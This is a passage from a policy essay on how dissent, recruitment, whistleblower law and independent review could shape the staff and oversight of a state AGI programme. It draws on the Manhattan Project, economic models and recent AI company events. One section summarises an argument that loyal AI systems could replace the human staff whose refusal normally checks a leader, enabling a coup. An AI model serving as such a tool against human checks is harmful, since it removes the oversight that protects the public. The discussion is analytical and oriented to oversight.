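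Patriots would stay longest. They would probably object through official channels and drop the matter once their superiors had decided. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes an exchange with General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of its Chicago laboratory, asked Groves whether he put the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. Groves replied that mankind came first, but challenged Compton to name an agency that could serve mankind better than the United States. A patriot like Groves can agree with a critic that mankind comes first and still see no reason to disobey.

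People who resigned from an AGI programme would still be exposed to the effects of what it built. Hirschman thought that people who cannot escape an organisation's effects have more reason to stay and argue. He also saw that this could become an excuse, because the worse the possible outcome, the easier it is for a critic to believe that she must stay and save her influence for later. Leaders can weaken such a critic's influence by treating her as the official sceptic, whose objections everyone expects and discounts.

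### Disciplining a leader by working half-heartedly

Staff can influence a leader without saying anything, because she needs them to carry out her orders. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005; final version 2009) models this influence. A leader chooses between two projects. She has private information about which is right, but she also has a favourite. An employee, who may have a different favourite, then decides whether to work hard. The project succeeds only if it is the right one and he works hard. He is less willing to work hard if he dislikes the project or suspects that the leader chose it only because she likes it.

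Suppose Wendy, who directs an AGI programme, must choose between training a larger model now and spending the year on tests. She values success at 2 if she chooses training and 1 if she chooses tests. Her information points to the right choice 70% of the time, and this year it points to tests. When her staff believe an order follows the evidence, they work hard 90% of the time on a project they like and 50% of the time on one they dislike.

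| What the staff prefer | Expected value to Wendy of ordering tests | Expected value to Wendy of ordering training |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.7 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.35 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.54 |
| Tests | 0.7 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.63 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.30 |

Wendy trains the model against the evidence if her staff share her taste. Otherwise she orders the tests, because a half-hearted training effort would probably fail.

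Landier and colleagues assume that the leader doesn't know exactly what her staff prefer. Let *s* be the chance that they share her preference, *a* the accuracy of her information, and *h* and *l* the chances that they work hard on a project they like and one they dislike. If success is worth *B* to her on her favourite project and *b* on the other, she follows evidence against her favourite when

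*a* × (*s* × *l* + (1 − *s*) × *h*) × *b* ≥ (1 − *a*) × (*s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *l*) × *B*.

In the example, this holds as long as *s* is at most about 63%. If people who agreed with Wendy were more eager to join, self-selection could push *s* above that limit without anyone intending it.

Disagreement also reduces effort, since people work less hard on projects they dislike. If the evidence favours each project half the time and the staff are evenly split, Wendy makes the right choice 70% of the time and her staff work hard 70% of the time, so 49% of projects succeed. If the staff all share her taste, she always orders training, which is right only half the time. The staff know that her order doesn't depend on the evidence, so they work hard less often. If the personal burden of working hard is spread evenly from zero up to some maximum, they do so about 64% of the time, and 32% of projects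 succeed.

On the same assumption about costs, and provided the disagreement is enough to make the leader follow the evidence, the benefit exceeds the cost when

2 × *a*² × (1 + *r*) > 1,

where *r* is how much the staff value success on a project they dislike compared with one they like. If they value it half as much, the leader's information must be right more than 58% of the time. If they would not work at all on a project they disliked, it must be right more than 71% of the time.

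Landier and colleagues therefore recommend more disagreement where leaders know much more than their staff. But they argue that a government should fill an agency with its own supporters when politicians know little more than the agency does, for example about whether a terrorist attack is likely.

An AGI programme would not fit either case neatly. Its director might know far more than the engineers about a rival's progress but far less about the AI system they were training. The employee in the theoretical model has no information of his own, so the model leaves out one of the best reasons to listen to critics. It also assumes that half-hearted work does no harm beyond wasting the project. An engineer who secured a dangerous system half-heartedly could cause the accident he was worried about.

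In a companion study, Landier and colleagues found that companies performed better when more of their top executives had been there before the chief executive arrived. They caution that the link could have other explanations. If it does reflect useful disagreement, a director who took over an existing company's staff would face more such disagreement than one who hired everyone for a new laboratory.

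### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project shows what can happen to dissent in a secret weapons programme. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but by the end of 1944 that fear had faded.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, arrived at Los Alamos with the British team in January 1944. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he said he worked on the bomb only because he feared Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner that March at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat asked to leave late that year, when it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their project. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once Germany was out of the race.

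The laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could disprove much of it, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless. He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and the head of the British team agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve, and because his colleagues never heard his criticism, his exit could not encourage anyone else to object.

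Rotblat later asked others why they had stayed. Most often they told him they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan and planned to debate its future in peacetime. Others feared for their careers. He thought all these people were a minority and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is the recollection of one man who had disagreed with them. But according to Byers, Richard Feynman, another Los Alamos physicist, similarly said that in the race to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined.

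### The scientists in Chicago

Dissent was much stronger at Compton's laboratory in Chicago. Byers attributes this partly to the pace of work. The Chicago scientists had solved most of their main problems by 1944 and had time to discuss what would follow, while Los Alamos was still racing to assemble the bombs. The army ordered the younger scientists in Chicago to meet only in twos and threes, but they organised seminars anyway. At first secrecy kept them from learning that senior colleagues were asking the same questions.

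On 11 June 1945, a committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck sent the government a report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan could start a nuclear arms race and ruin the chance of an international agreement to prevent one. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of many nations. The committee expected critics to find it strange that scientists who had started the project were reluctant to use the bomb, and answered that they had built it so quickly because they feared Germany. Officials blacked out some of the report's sentences.

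Compton sent the report on with a covering memo. Byers thinks he meant to blunt the report's effect, because he said that a panel of scientific advisers would soon deal with the matter and wrongly claimed that the report had left out two important considerations. Compton sat on the panel himself, with J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June, the four men acknowledged in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that their fellow scientists disagreed, but wrote that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also claimed no special competence on political and military questions.

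The committee that advised the president on the bomb accepted the panel's view on 21 June, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. On 1 June, ten days before Franck and colleagues finished their report, the committee had already recommended using the bomb as soon as possible.

Leo Szilard, a physicist on Franck's committee, then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Gest signed a version at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, and searched the archives decades later. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted about 152 signatures: 18 on a draft of 13 July, 67 on the final Chicago version of 17 July, and 67 at Oak Ridge on a text that called for a demonstration. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Teller out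 of circulating the petition.

The same month, Compton had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the Chicago staff. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) records 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the scientists in the divisions he polled.

| What the scientists wanted | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring a quick surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
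| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but not use it in war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who worked for Groves, later added the top two rows and wrote that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third rows and found that 72% wanted a demonstration and a new chance for Japan to surrender first. The 46% who chose a "military demonstration" appear in both totals, and some of them may have been thinking of an attack on a military base. Only 15% chose the option closest to what the government did.

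### Why the objections changed so little

Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels, and he gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Nichols and Nichols passed it to Groves, whose office delivered it to the secretary of war's office on 1 August. An aide put it in a secret file. Nichols had recommended sending the papers to the president with suitable comments, partly because he thought this would make it easier to control scientists with political ideas. In a memo the next year, an officer gave three reasons for stopping the petition: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the panel, and Truman was out of the country. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

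The scientists' petition might have failed even if Truman had read it. Ralph Bard, a senior Navy official on the committee that advised the president, objected to using the bomb without warning and resigned. According to an account Gest quotes, Bard then met Truman and argued that an invasion of Japan would not be necessary, and Truman assured him that he had thought carefully about the invasion. Gest expected the petition to influence, at most, the choice of targets.

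The Chicago scientists also had little work left to withhold. In Landier and colleagues' model, an employee can influence his boss because she needs his effort, but by July 1945 the government no longer needed much from Chicago to finish the first bombs. It still needed Los Alamos, but almost nobody there slowed down. Critics in an AGI programme could be in the same position as the Chicago scientists if they worked mostly in policy or long-term safety research while enthusiasts trained the models.

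Most of the dissenters had joined willingly, and nothing suggests that managers had hired the wrong people. Their reason for joining had disappeared, but the project continued. In March 1945, Groves had agreed with a senior War Department official that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to continue the project. A hawk who joined an AGI programme to beat a rival could likewise become a critic if that rival gave up.

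The dissent mattered more after the war, when Szilard helped lead the successful campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. He tried to publish his petition soon after the bombings, but officials kept it classified until 1958. An officer explained that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project.

### Protest at AI companies

AI researchers who object to what their companies are doing have had more ways to be heard. William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, describes using several of them at OpenAI, where he spent three years on teams preparing to control highly capable systems. The first draft of the company's rules for measuring dangerous abilities did not say whether it would release a system rated "Critical", the highest level of risk. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release systems rated High or Critical unless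 it could reduce the risk, and the company made that promise. The chief executive could still overrule the company's safety advisers.

Saunders later lost trust in OpenAI's leaders and resigned. He planned to leave quietly to avoid making trouble for people who wanted to stay. He decided to speak out when he learned that the company expected departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, or risk losing shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI withdrew the terms after they became public. By the time Saunders wrote about this, many, possibly all, of the people who had won the promise on dangerous systems by speaking up had left too, so few would be there to defend it if the company wanted to reconsider.

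In June 2024, Saunders and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to punish employees who went public with concerns about risk after other routes had failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a threat to leave can be, though they used it to support their chief executive. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board brought him back within days. Almost everyone made the threat together, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. A handful of safety researchers would not have had the same effect, and if a government had a monopoly on AGI work, its staff would have nowhere comparable to go.

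### What secrecy would close, and what the law leaves open

In a classified programme, staff could still argue with their managers and resign, but they could not tell outsiders what had worried them. An open letter about a secret test result would be unconvincing unless it revealed the result, which would be a crime. The first page of the Franck Report carried a warning that showing it to an unauthorised person would break the Espionage Act, even though much of the report dealt with diplomacy.

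Some legal routes would remain. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, staff and contractors of intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. The term covers serious abuses and violations of the law, but not differences of opinion about public policy. An engineer could probably report that her managers had falsified a test. But if they had properly run a two-week test that she thought should have lasted ten weeks, officials could dismiss her complaint as a difference of opinion. Many of the most important disagreements in an AGI programme might be differences of opinion like this one.

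Whistleblower protection also depends on who runs the programme. Most federal employees outside the intelligence agencies are protected if they take classified evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public safety to an inspector general, but not if they give it to a newspaper. A separate law protects employees of Pentagon contractors, with an exception for the intelligence agencies. A government could therefore change its researchers' rights by moving the programme to another department.

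Officials are not allowed to revoke someone's security clearance as punishment for a lawful report. But since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, judges have rarely questioned the merits of clearance decisions. A researcher who lost her clearance could not do her job, whatever reason officials gave.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. As introduced, the bill would protect AI staff who reported security failures or serious dangers from AI to their managers, federal officials or Congress, and would let them seek compensation for retaliation. It would probably help most if a contractor built AGI, and it would not allow anyone to publish classified information. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, protects certain safety staff at AI developers who report a catastrophic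 risk, but its definition of such a risk excludes the lawful activities of the federal government.

A researcher who used these channels would still be better placed than Szilard was. Officials hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress during the war, as Saunders points out, so no committee of elected critics could have called Groves to answer the petition. An AGI researcher who reached an intelligence committee would at least be talking to people outside the programme who had the power to question it. But the committee's members would need to understand a technical warning, and they might hear only the programme's own experts in reply.

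### When AI does most of the work

All these forms of influence weaken if leaders stop needing their staff. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this argument about coups in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. Leaders have always needed many people's cooperation to seize a country, and those people can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors argued that sufficiently capable AI systems, if loyal to a leader, could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal might have stopped a coup.

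A research programme could lose the same check without anyone planning a coup. Suppose Wendy replaces her staff with AI systems that work equally hard on any project. When the evidence favours tests, ordering them is worth 0.7 to her and ordering training is worth 0.6, so she orders tests. This is better than having staff who share her enthusiasm, and more of her projects would succeed because none would be done half-heartedly. But if success with training were worth 3 to her, ordering it would be worth 0.9 and she would ignore the evidence. With staff who preferred tests, she would still have ordered tests, because their reluctance would have cut the value of ordering training to 0.45, compared with 0.63 for tests.

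AI systems might also refuse or report some orders if their developers trained them to. The people who controlled that training would decide which objections the systems could raise.

The few people still supervising the work would matter much more. Suppose one researcher in five would refuse to hide a dangerous test result. In a randomly chosen staff of 300, someone would almost certainly refuse. The chance that nobody would refuse is about 11% in a random group of ten and 51% in a random group of three. Managers would not choose those three at random, however. They could examine each person's opinions and loyalties far more closely than with a staff of 300, and they might prefer people who had never caused a delay.

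## What a programme could do to change who joins and stays

To attract more cautious researchers, managers of a state AGI programme could start by rewriting the job advertisement, which would cost almost nothing. The best evidence that wording can change who applies comes from a police force.

### The recruitment message

Elizabeth Linos, who studies public management at Harvard, tested whether different advertisements would attract different people to the police in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The force was 78% white and 93% male in a city that was 56% white, according to *Nudging Diversity* (Linos, 2021). The Council on Criminal Justice's *Changing Police Recruitment Messages Attracts a Larger and More Diverse Applicant Pool* describes the experiment. From about 22,000 households on the voters' register, Linos randomly chose nearly 10,000 and sent each a postcard with one of four messages. The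 other households got nothing.

The application rates below are from the Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019). The numbers of applicants are estimates based on those rates and the total of 73 applications.

| Message on the postcard | Share who applied | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| No postcard | 0.21% | 25 |
| Serving the community | 0.32% | 8 |
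| The difference an officer makes | 0.44% | 11 |
| A long-term career | 0.56% | 14 |
| The challenge of the job | 0.60% | 15 |

Only the career and challenge postcards clearly did better than no postcard. Non-white people who received either one were four times as likely to apply as those who received nothing. The extra applicants did as well on the tests as the others and were no more likely to drop out. Eight postcard recipients joined the force, at a cost of about $500 each.

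Linos argues that a good recruitment message tells people something about the job that is new, realistic and important to them. Most people who wanted to serve the public presumably already knew that police officers do so. An appeal to patriotism might add few people to an AGI programme for the same reason, while a message about independent safety reviews might attract researchers who had assumed there would be none.

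But the experiment was small, and a gap as large as 15 applicants to eight would appear by chance about one time in five if the challenge and service messages worked equally well. Results also differed between cities. In Portland, Oregon, a postcard about serving the neighbourhood may have put people off. When the Behavioral Insights Team combined results from Chattanooga and two other cities, the service message, but not the challenge message, raised the share of applicants who were black. *Motivational signals in public sector job advertisements* found that German public employers received better applications when their advertisements appealed to a desire to help others, although better employers may be more likely to write such advertisements.

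None of these studies shows that wording can attract people with better judgement. *Police Recruitment and Officer Quality*, a registered pilot experiment, will examine how people who make few errors in decisions about deadly force respond to different recruitment campaigns. Researchers planned to run it between August and December 2026.

An AGI programme would also have to decide whom it was willing to put off. Suppose a field includes 300 people who are strong security hawks and 300 who are strong safety idealists. An appeal to beat a rival persuades 60% of the hawks and 20% of the idealists to apply, while an appeal about safety does the reverse. The first appeal would draw 180 hawks and 60 idealists, and the second would swap those numbers. Managers could send each group a different letter, but researchers talk to one another. If the safety message were untrue, the idealists would find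 out within months and might leave together.

### Written limits on the programme's purpose

Ruling out some uses of the system would change the job itself as well as how the programme describes it to recruits. Aiken and colleagues' survey suggests that such limits could attract some critics of defence work, but that a statement of principles might not, perhaps because respondents doubted that the Pentagon's principles would bind anyone.

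Suppose Yasmin would need an extra $100,000 a year to work on a system that might choose military targets. If officials promise not to use it that way but she thinks there is a 60% chance they will break the promise, the promise is worth about $40,000 a year to her. If Congress writes the limit into law and she thinks there is a 20% chance it will be broken, the law is worth about $80,000. She would also want some way to check that the limit was being followed, because an engineer in one part of a secret programme might never learn how another part used her model.

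*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the fullest published design for such a programme. Hastings-Woodhouse took no position on whether the United States should start one. She recommended that its leaders stay willing to give up the race if they could not win it safely, and that they plan from the start how to use any advantage without violence or taking away rivals' sovereignty.

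Commitments like these might attract people who object to seeking military dominance. The same commitments would probably deter hawks who want the largest possible lead, while patriots might accept whatever limits the government chose. The armed forces would also be unable to use the system for some purposes, which was the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's terms.

### Fixed-term posts

A researcher who would never leave her company permanently might spend two years in government, especially if the company kept her job open. Short posts would therefore attract more people with good outside options, but they would deter people who wanted security and perhaps some who could not move their families for so short a time.

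There is little direct evidence on how such posts would change a programme's staff. *Getting your foot in the door* (2025), from Harvard's People Lab, examines what shapes the government careers of similarly motivated people. That approach is useful here because a researcher may be willing to serve but lack an easy way in.

Someone with a job to return to risks less by refusing an improper order. But if her employer wanted government contracts, it might disapprove of her refusal. The employer would also help decide whom to send, and might offer engineers it could spare.

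High turnover would slow the work and expose secrets to more people. A programme with 300 posts and two-year terms would need 150 new people a year, and 1,500 people would learn some of its secrets over ten years. If each took six months to understand the systems, a quarter of the staff would still be learning at any time. A year-long clearance investigation would take half as long as the job.

### Moving whole teams

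The government could recruit whole teams from a company. This would bring in people who would not have come alone, including researchers with moderate views who had no strong reason to apply. Colleagues who knew each other's opinions would also stay together, which might make it easier for them to object as a group.

But a team brings its company's self-selection with it, so anyone who had refused to join the company would still be missing. It also brings its habits. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report on how a national project might work. They concluded that Silicon Valley's culture of moving fast was incompatible with the security such a project would need. They also reported that executives at some top laboratories had shut down their own researchers' calls for better security.

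Security checks could also break up a team, such as the four colleagues who would gain from joining only if all four went. If one failed the check, the other three would have nothing to gain by moving. If two failed, the remaining two would each lose by moving, so the programme would recruit none of the four.

### Job protection

Rules that make staff hard to dismiss would appeal to critics who expect to annoy their managers, but they would also protect people who do little work. Gibbs (2019), in *Civil Service Reform, Self-Selection, and Bureaucratic Performance*, modelled how such rules affect officials who care about the results of their work and officials who only want the job.

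In the model, a manager watches each new official for a trial period and then tries to dismiss those who seem unmotivated. The attempt fails with probability *ρ*, which measures the strength of the protection. An unmotivated official can work hard during the trial to pass as motivated. If keeping the job is worth *R* to him, passing gains him (1 − *ρ*) × *R*, because he had a chance *ρ* of keeping it anyway. A motivated official has to put in at least that much effort to stand out. If *m* is the most effort she is willing to put in, with both measured in dollars, she stays only when

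(1 − *ρ*) × *R* ≤ *m*.

Suppose the job is worth $100,000 to the unmotivated official, and the motivated official will put in effort worth up to $50,000. The motivated official then stays only if at least half of all attempted dismissals fail. With weaker protection, competing with people who are pretending to care takes more effort than she is willing to give, and she leaves after the trial.

Below that threshold, a little more protection only makes unmotivated officials harder to remove. At the threshold, performance jumps because motivated officials stay, and beyond it performance falls again. Gibbs found that the best policy is just enough protection to keep motivated officials, which may be none if they would stay without it. If they do need some protection, letting managers dismiss anyone at will works no better than letting them dismiss nobody. Higher pay does not necessarily help,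 because it also gives unmotivated officials more reason to pretend to be motivated.

The manager and the motivated officials in this model want the same thing, so the manager never tries to dismiss them, but a safety idealist's manager might. Suppose the managers of an AGI programme want to dismiss 20 poor performers and four critics, and the rules block half of all dismissals. The programme would keep two of the critics and ten of the poor performers. Protecting only people who had made a formal safety objection would reduce the number of poor performers kept, but a poor performer who expected to lose his job could then file an objection.

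Staff with secure jobs can also restrain politicians. Ujhelyi (2014), in *Civil Service Reform*, found that society often has to choose between improving the civil service and improving how politicians behave. Officials with secure jobs can undermine a policy they dislike, but a bad politician who cannot remove good officials may choose better policies.

There is some historical evidence that protecting staff from political interference improves their work. Aneja and Xu studied post offices in more than 2,300 American cities between 1875 and 1905, as a law providing this protection spread from city to city. Delivery errors fell and productivity rose, especially in election years, when the law reduced turnover. But postal delivery is much easier to measure than AI research, and an AGI programme might not last long enough to benefit from a stable staff.

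US policy has recently moved towards less job protection. In June 2026, President Trump put about 8,000 high-ranking civil servants into a category of staff whom the government can dismiss for any reason (Hsu, 2026, *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*). Some of the posts are in the Defense Department (Wagner, 2026, *Trump strips civil-service protections from thousands of feds*). By August, agencies were advertising jobs as part of the new category or planned for it (Wagner, 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*). Applicants for those jobs can therefore consider the lack of protection before they apply.

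The courts may still limit the president's power to dismiss officials. According to Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, federal judge Jesse Furman ruled in October against dismissals that the administration had based on the president's constitutional powers. The ruling concerned a separate question from Trump's June order.

### Clearance rules

Security clearance narrows the range of people a programme can hire. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, investigators may look into an applicant's finances and criminal record, interview friends and relatives, and use a lie detector, a process that can take months or years. Some applicants who would have passed give up because the process is long. In police recruitment, the Behavioral Insights Team (2019) found that administrative hurdles made many eligible candidates drop out.

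Nationality is probably the biggest constraint. Nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China, by one count that AI Frontiers cites. That count is based on where people took their first degree, so it includes some who are now American citizens and many who have never worked in the United States. Harris and Harris reported that a large fraction of the researchers at leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals.

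They wanted strict checks because China's government is known to use people with family or financial ties to the country as sources, including US citizens. But excluding everyone with such ties would also remove many of the people who know Chinese AI research best. Without them, the remaining staff might be slower to notice when intelligence about a rival's progress was exaggerated. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's haste on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. She wanted a separate body to assess rivals, so that the people building AGI could not exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

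The strictest security rules need not cover everyone. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a start-up than live in rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models, replied that most laboratory work does not require direct access to a leading model's weights, the files someone would need to copy it. Only small groups would have to work in isolation.

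A programme could choose from more candidates by requiring the strictest security check only for staff who handle the model weights. Suppose 1,000 good candidates apply for 300 posts, but only 500 could pass that check in time. If every post requires it, the programme must choose from those 500. If only 60 posts do, it can fill the other 240 from nearly the whole group. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed something similar for a team developing ways to verify international agreements on AI. The team would sit outside the core programme, with lighter clearances, and could work with other countries. This would bring in foreign researchers and perhaps some idealists who wanted a treaty, but it would keep them away from decisions about training the models.

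### Safety staff with another employer

The government could also have people who do not work for the programme's director check the programme. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to stop the programme from training a larger model or deploying a new one. She based the selection of its members on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members, no more than three from one party, and the Senate must confirm them. That agency can only make recommendations, so she cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for nuclear power stations, as the closest example of the authority her board would need.

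At several points, engineers would have to convince the board that a model was safe: before training began, after the first stage of training, before anyone used the model inside the programme, and before it gained access to new systems or data. At each point, a separate team with no part in managing the risk would estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Auditors, possibly under a special inspector general, would examine whether the safety methods worked. Staff who disagreed with a technical decision could take it to a panel outside their chain of command, and someone else would present their case so that they could stay anonymous.

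Posts like these would add people who were unwilling to help build AGI but willing to check the work of those who did. Many researchers at Britain's institute made a similar choice. However, the core programme might lose some of its idealists to the board, leaving the engineers who trained the models more alike.

Selection would shape the board too, because officials would have to decide who counted as an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew the ideas were more worried. She wanted members who understood such risks, so her board would probably be more worried than the field as a whole. A president who chose members for their research records alone could appoint a less worried board. Limiting how many members come from one political party would not prevent either result.

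The voting rule would matter as well. If each of five board members independently had an 80% chance of approving a training run, a simple majority vote would approve it 94% of the time. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted more than a simple majority for the most serious decisions. If that meant four votes out of five, the board would approve the run 74% of the time. Keeping the simple majority but choosing more sceptical members, each with a 70% chance of approving, would lower the approval rate only from 94% to 84%.

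Formal independence would not be enough to protect the board. In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse named the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as an obvious source of experts for it. A year later, the centre had lost its director and other staff and had stopped publishing its test results. A separate employer would protect reviewers from the programme's director, but they would still depend on Congress for funding, and the president could appoint people who approved everything.

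### Slower and leakier?

A director could object that a mix of hawks, idealists and short-term staff would argue more and need more supervision than a like-minded staff. If a rival were close behind, the resulting delays could be dangerous. Harris and Harris wanted strong oversight but thought the United States needed to move quickly.

Managers might also fear that critics would leak more than enthusiasts, though nobody has shown that they do. If each of 300 staff had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking an important secret in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26%. If 30 of them were ten times as likely to leak as the rest, it would be about 44%. Hastings-Woodhouse recommended letting any technical employee halt a training run immediately, as Toyota lets factory workers stop a production line. She acknowledged that someone could use this power for sabotage while claiming to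 be worried about safety, so she proposed requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour.

Outside review might do more than recruitment could to make a programme cautious, and it might slow the work less. A programme would need hundreds of specialists, and even a large change in who applied might leave cautious people in the minority. A review board needs only a handful of members, who would not have to share an office with the engineers. Most of them would never need a copy of the model's weights.

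But the reviewers would depend partly on insiders to tell them where to look. Suppose ten engineers know about a hidden flaw. The reviewers have a 30% chance of finding it alone and an 80% chance if at least one engineer tells them. If each engineer has a 5% chance of telling them, they find the flaw about half the time. If recruitment raised each engineer's chance of telling them to 20%, they would find it about three-quarters of the time. Hastings-Woodhouse would reduce this dependence by requiring engineers to report at regular intervals, whenever the programme greatly increased its computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Those reports would cover only dangers that somebody had already thought to list or test for.

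Strong review would also be slow. Hastings-Woodhouse concluded that following her rules would delay AGI until researchers found better ways to test and control advanced models, and she thought the programme should accept the delay. A government that founded its programme to win a race might refuse, so Congress would probably have to create the board before the work began.
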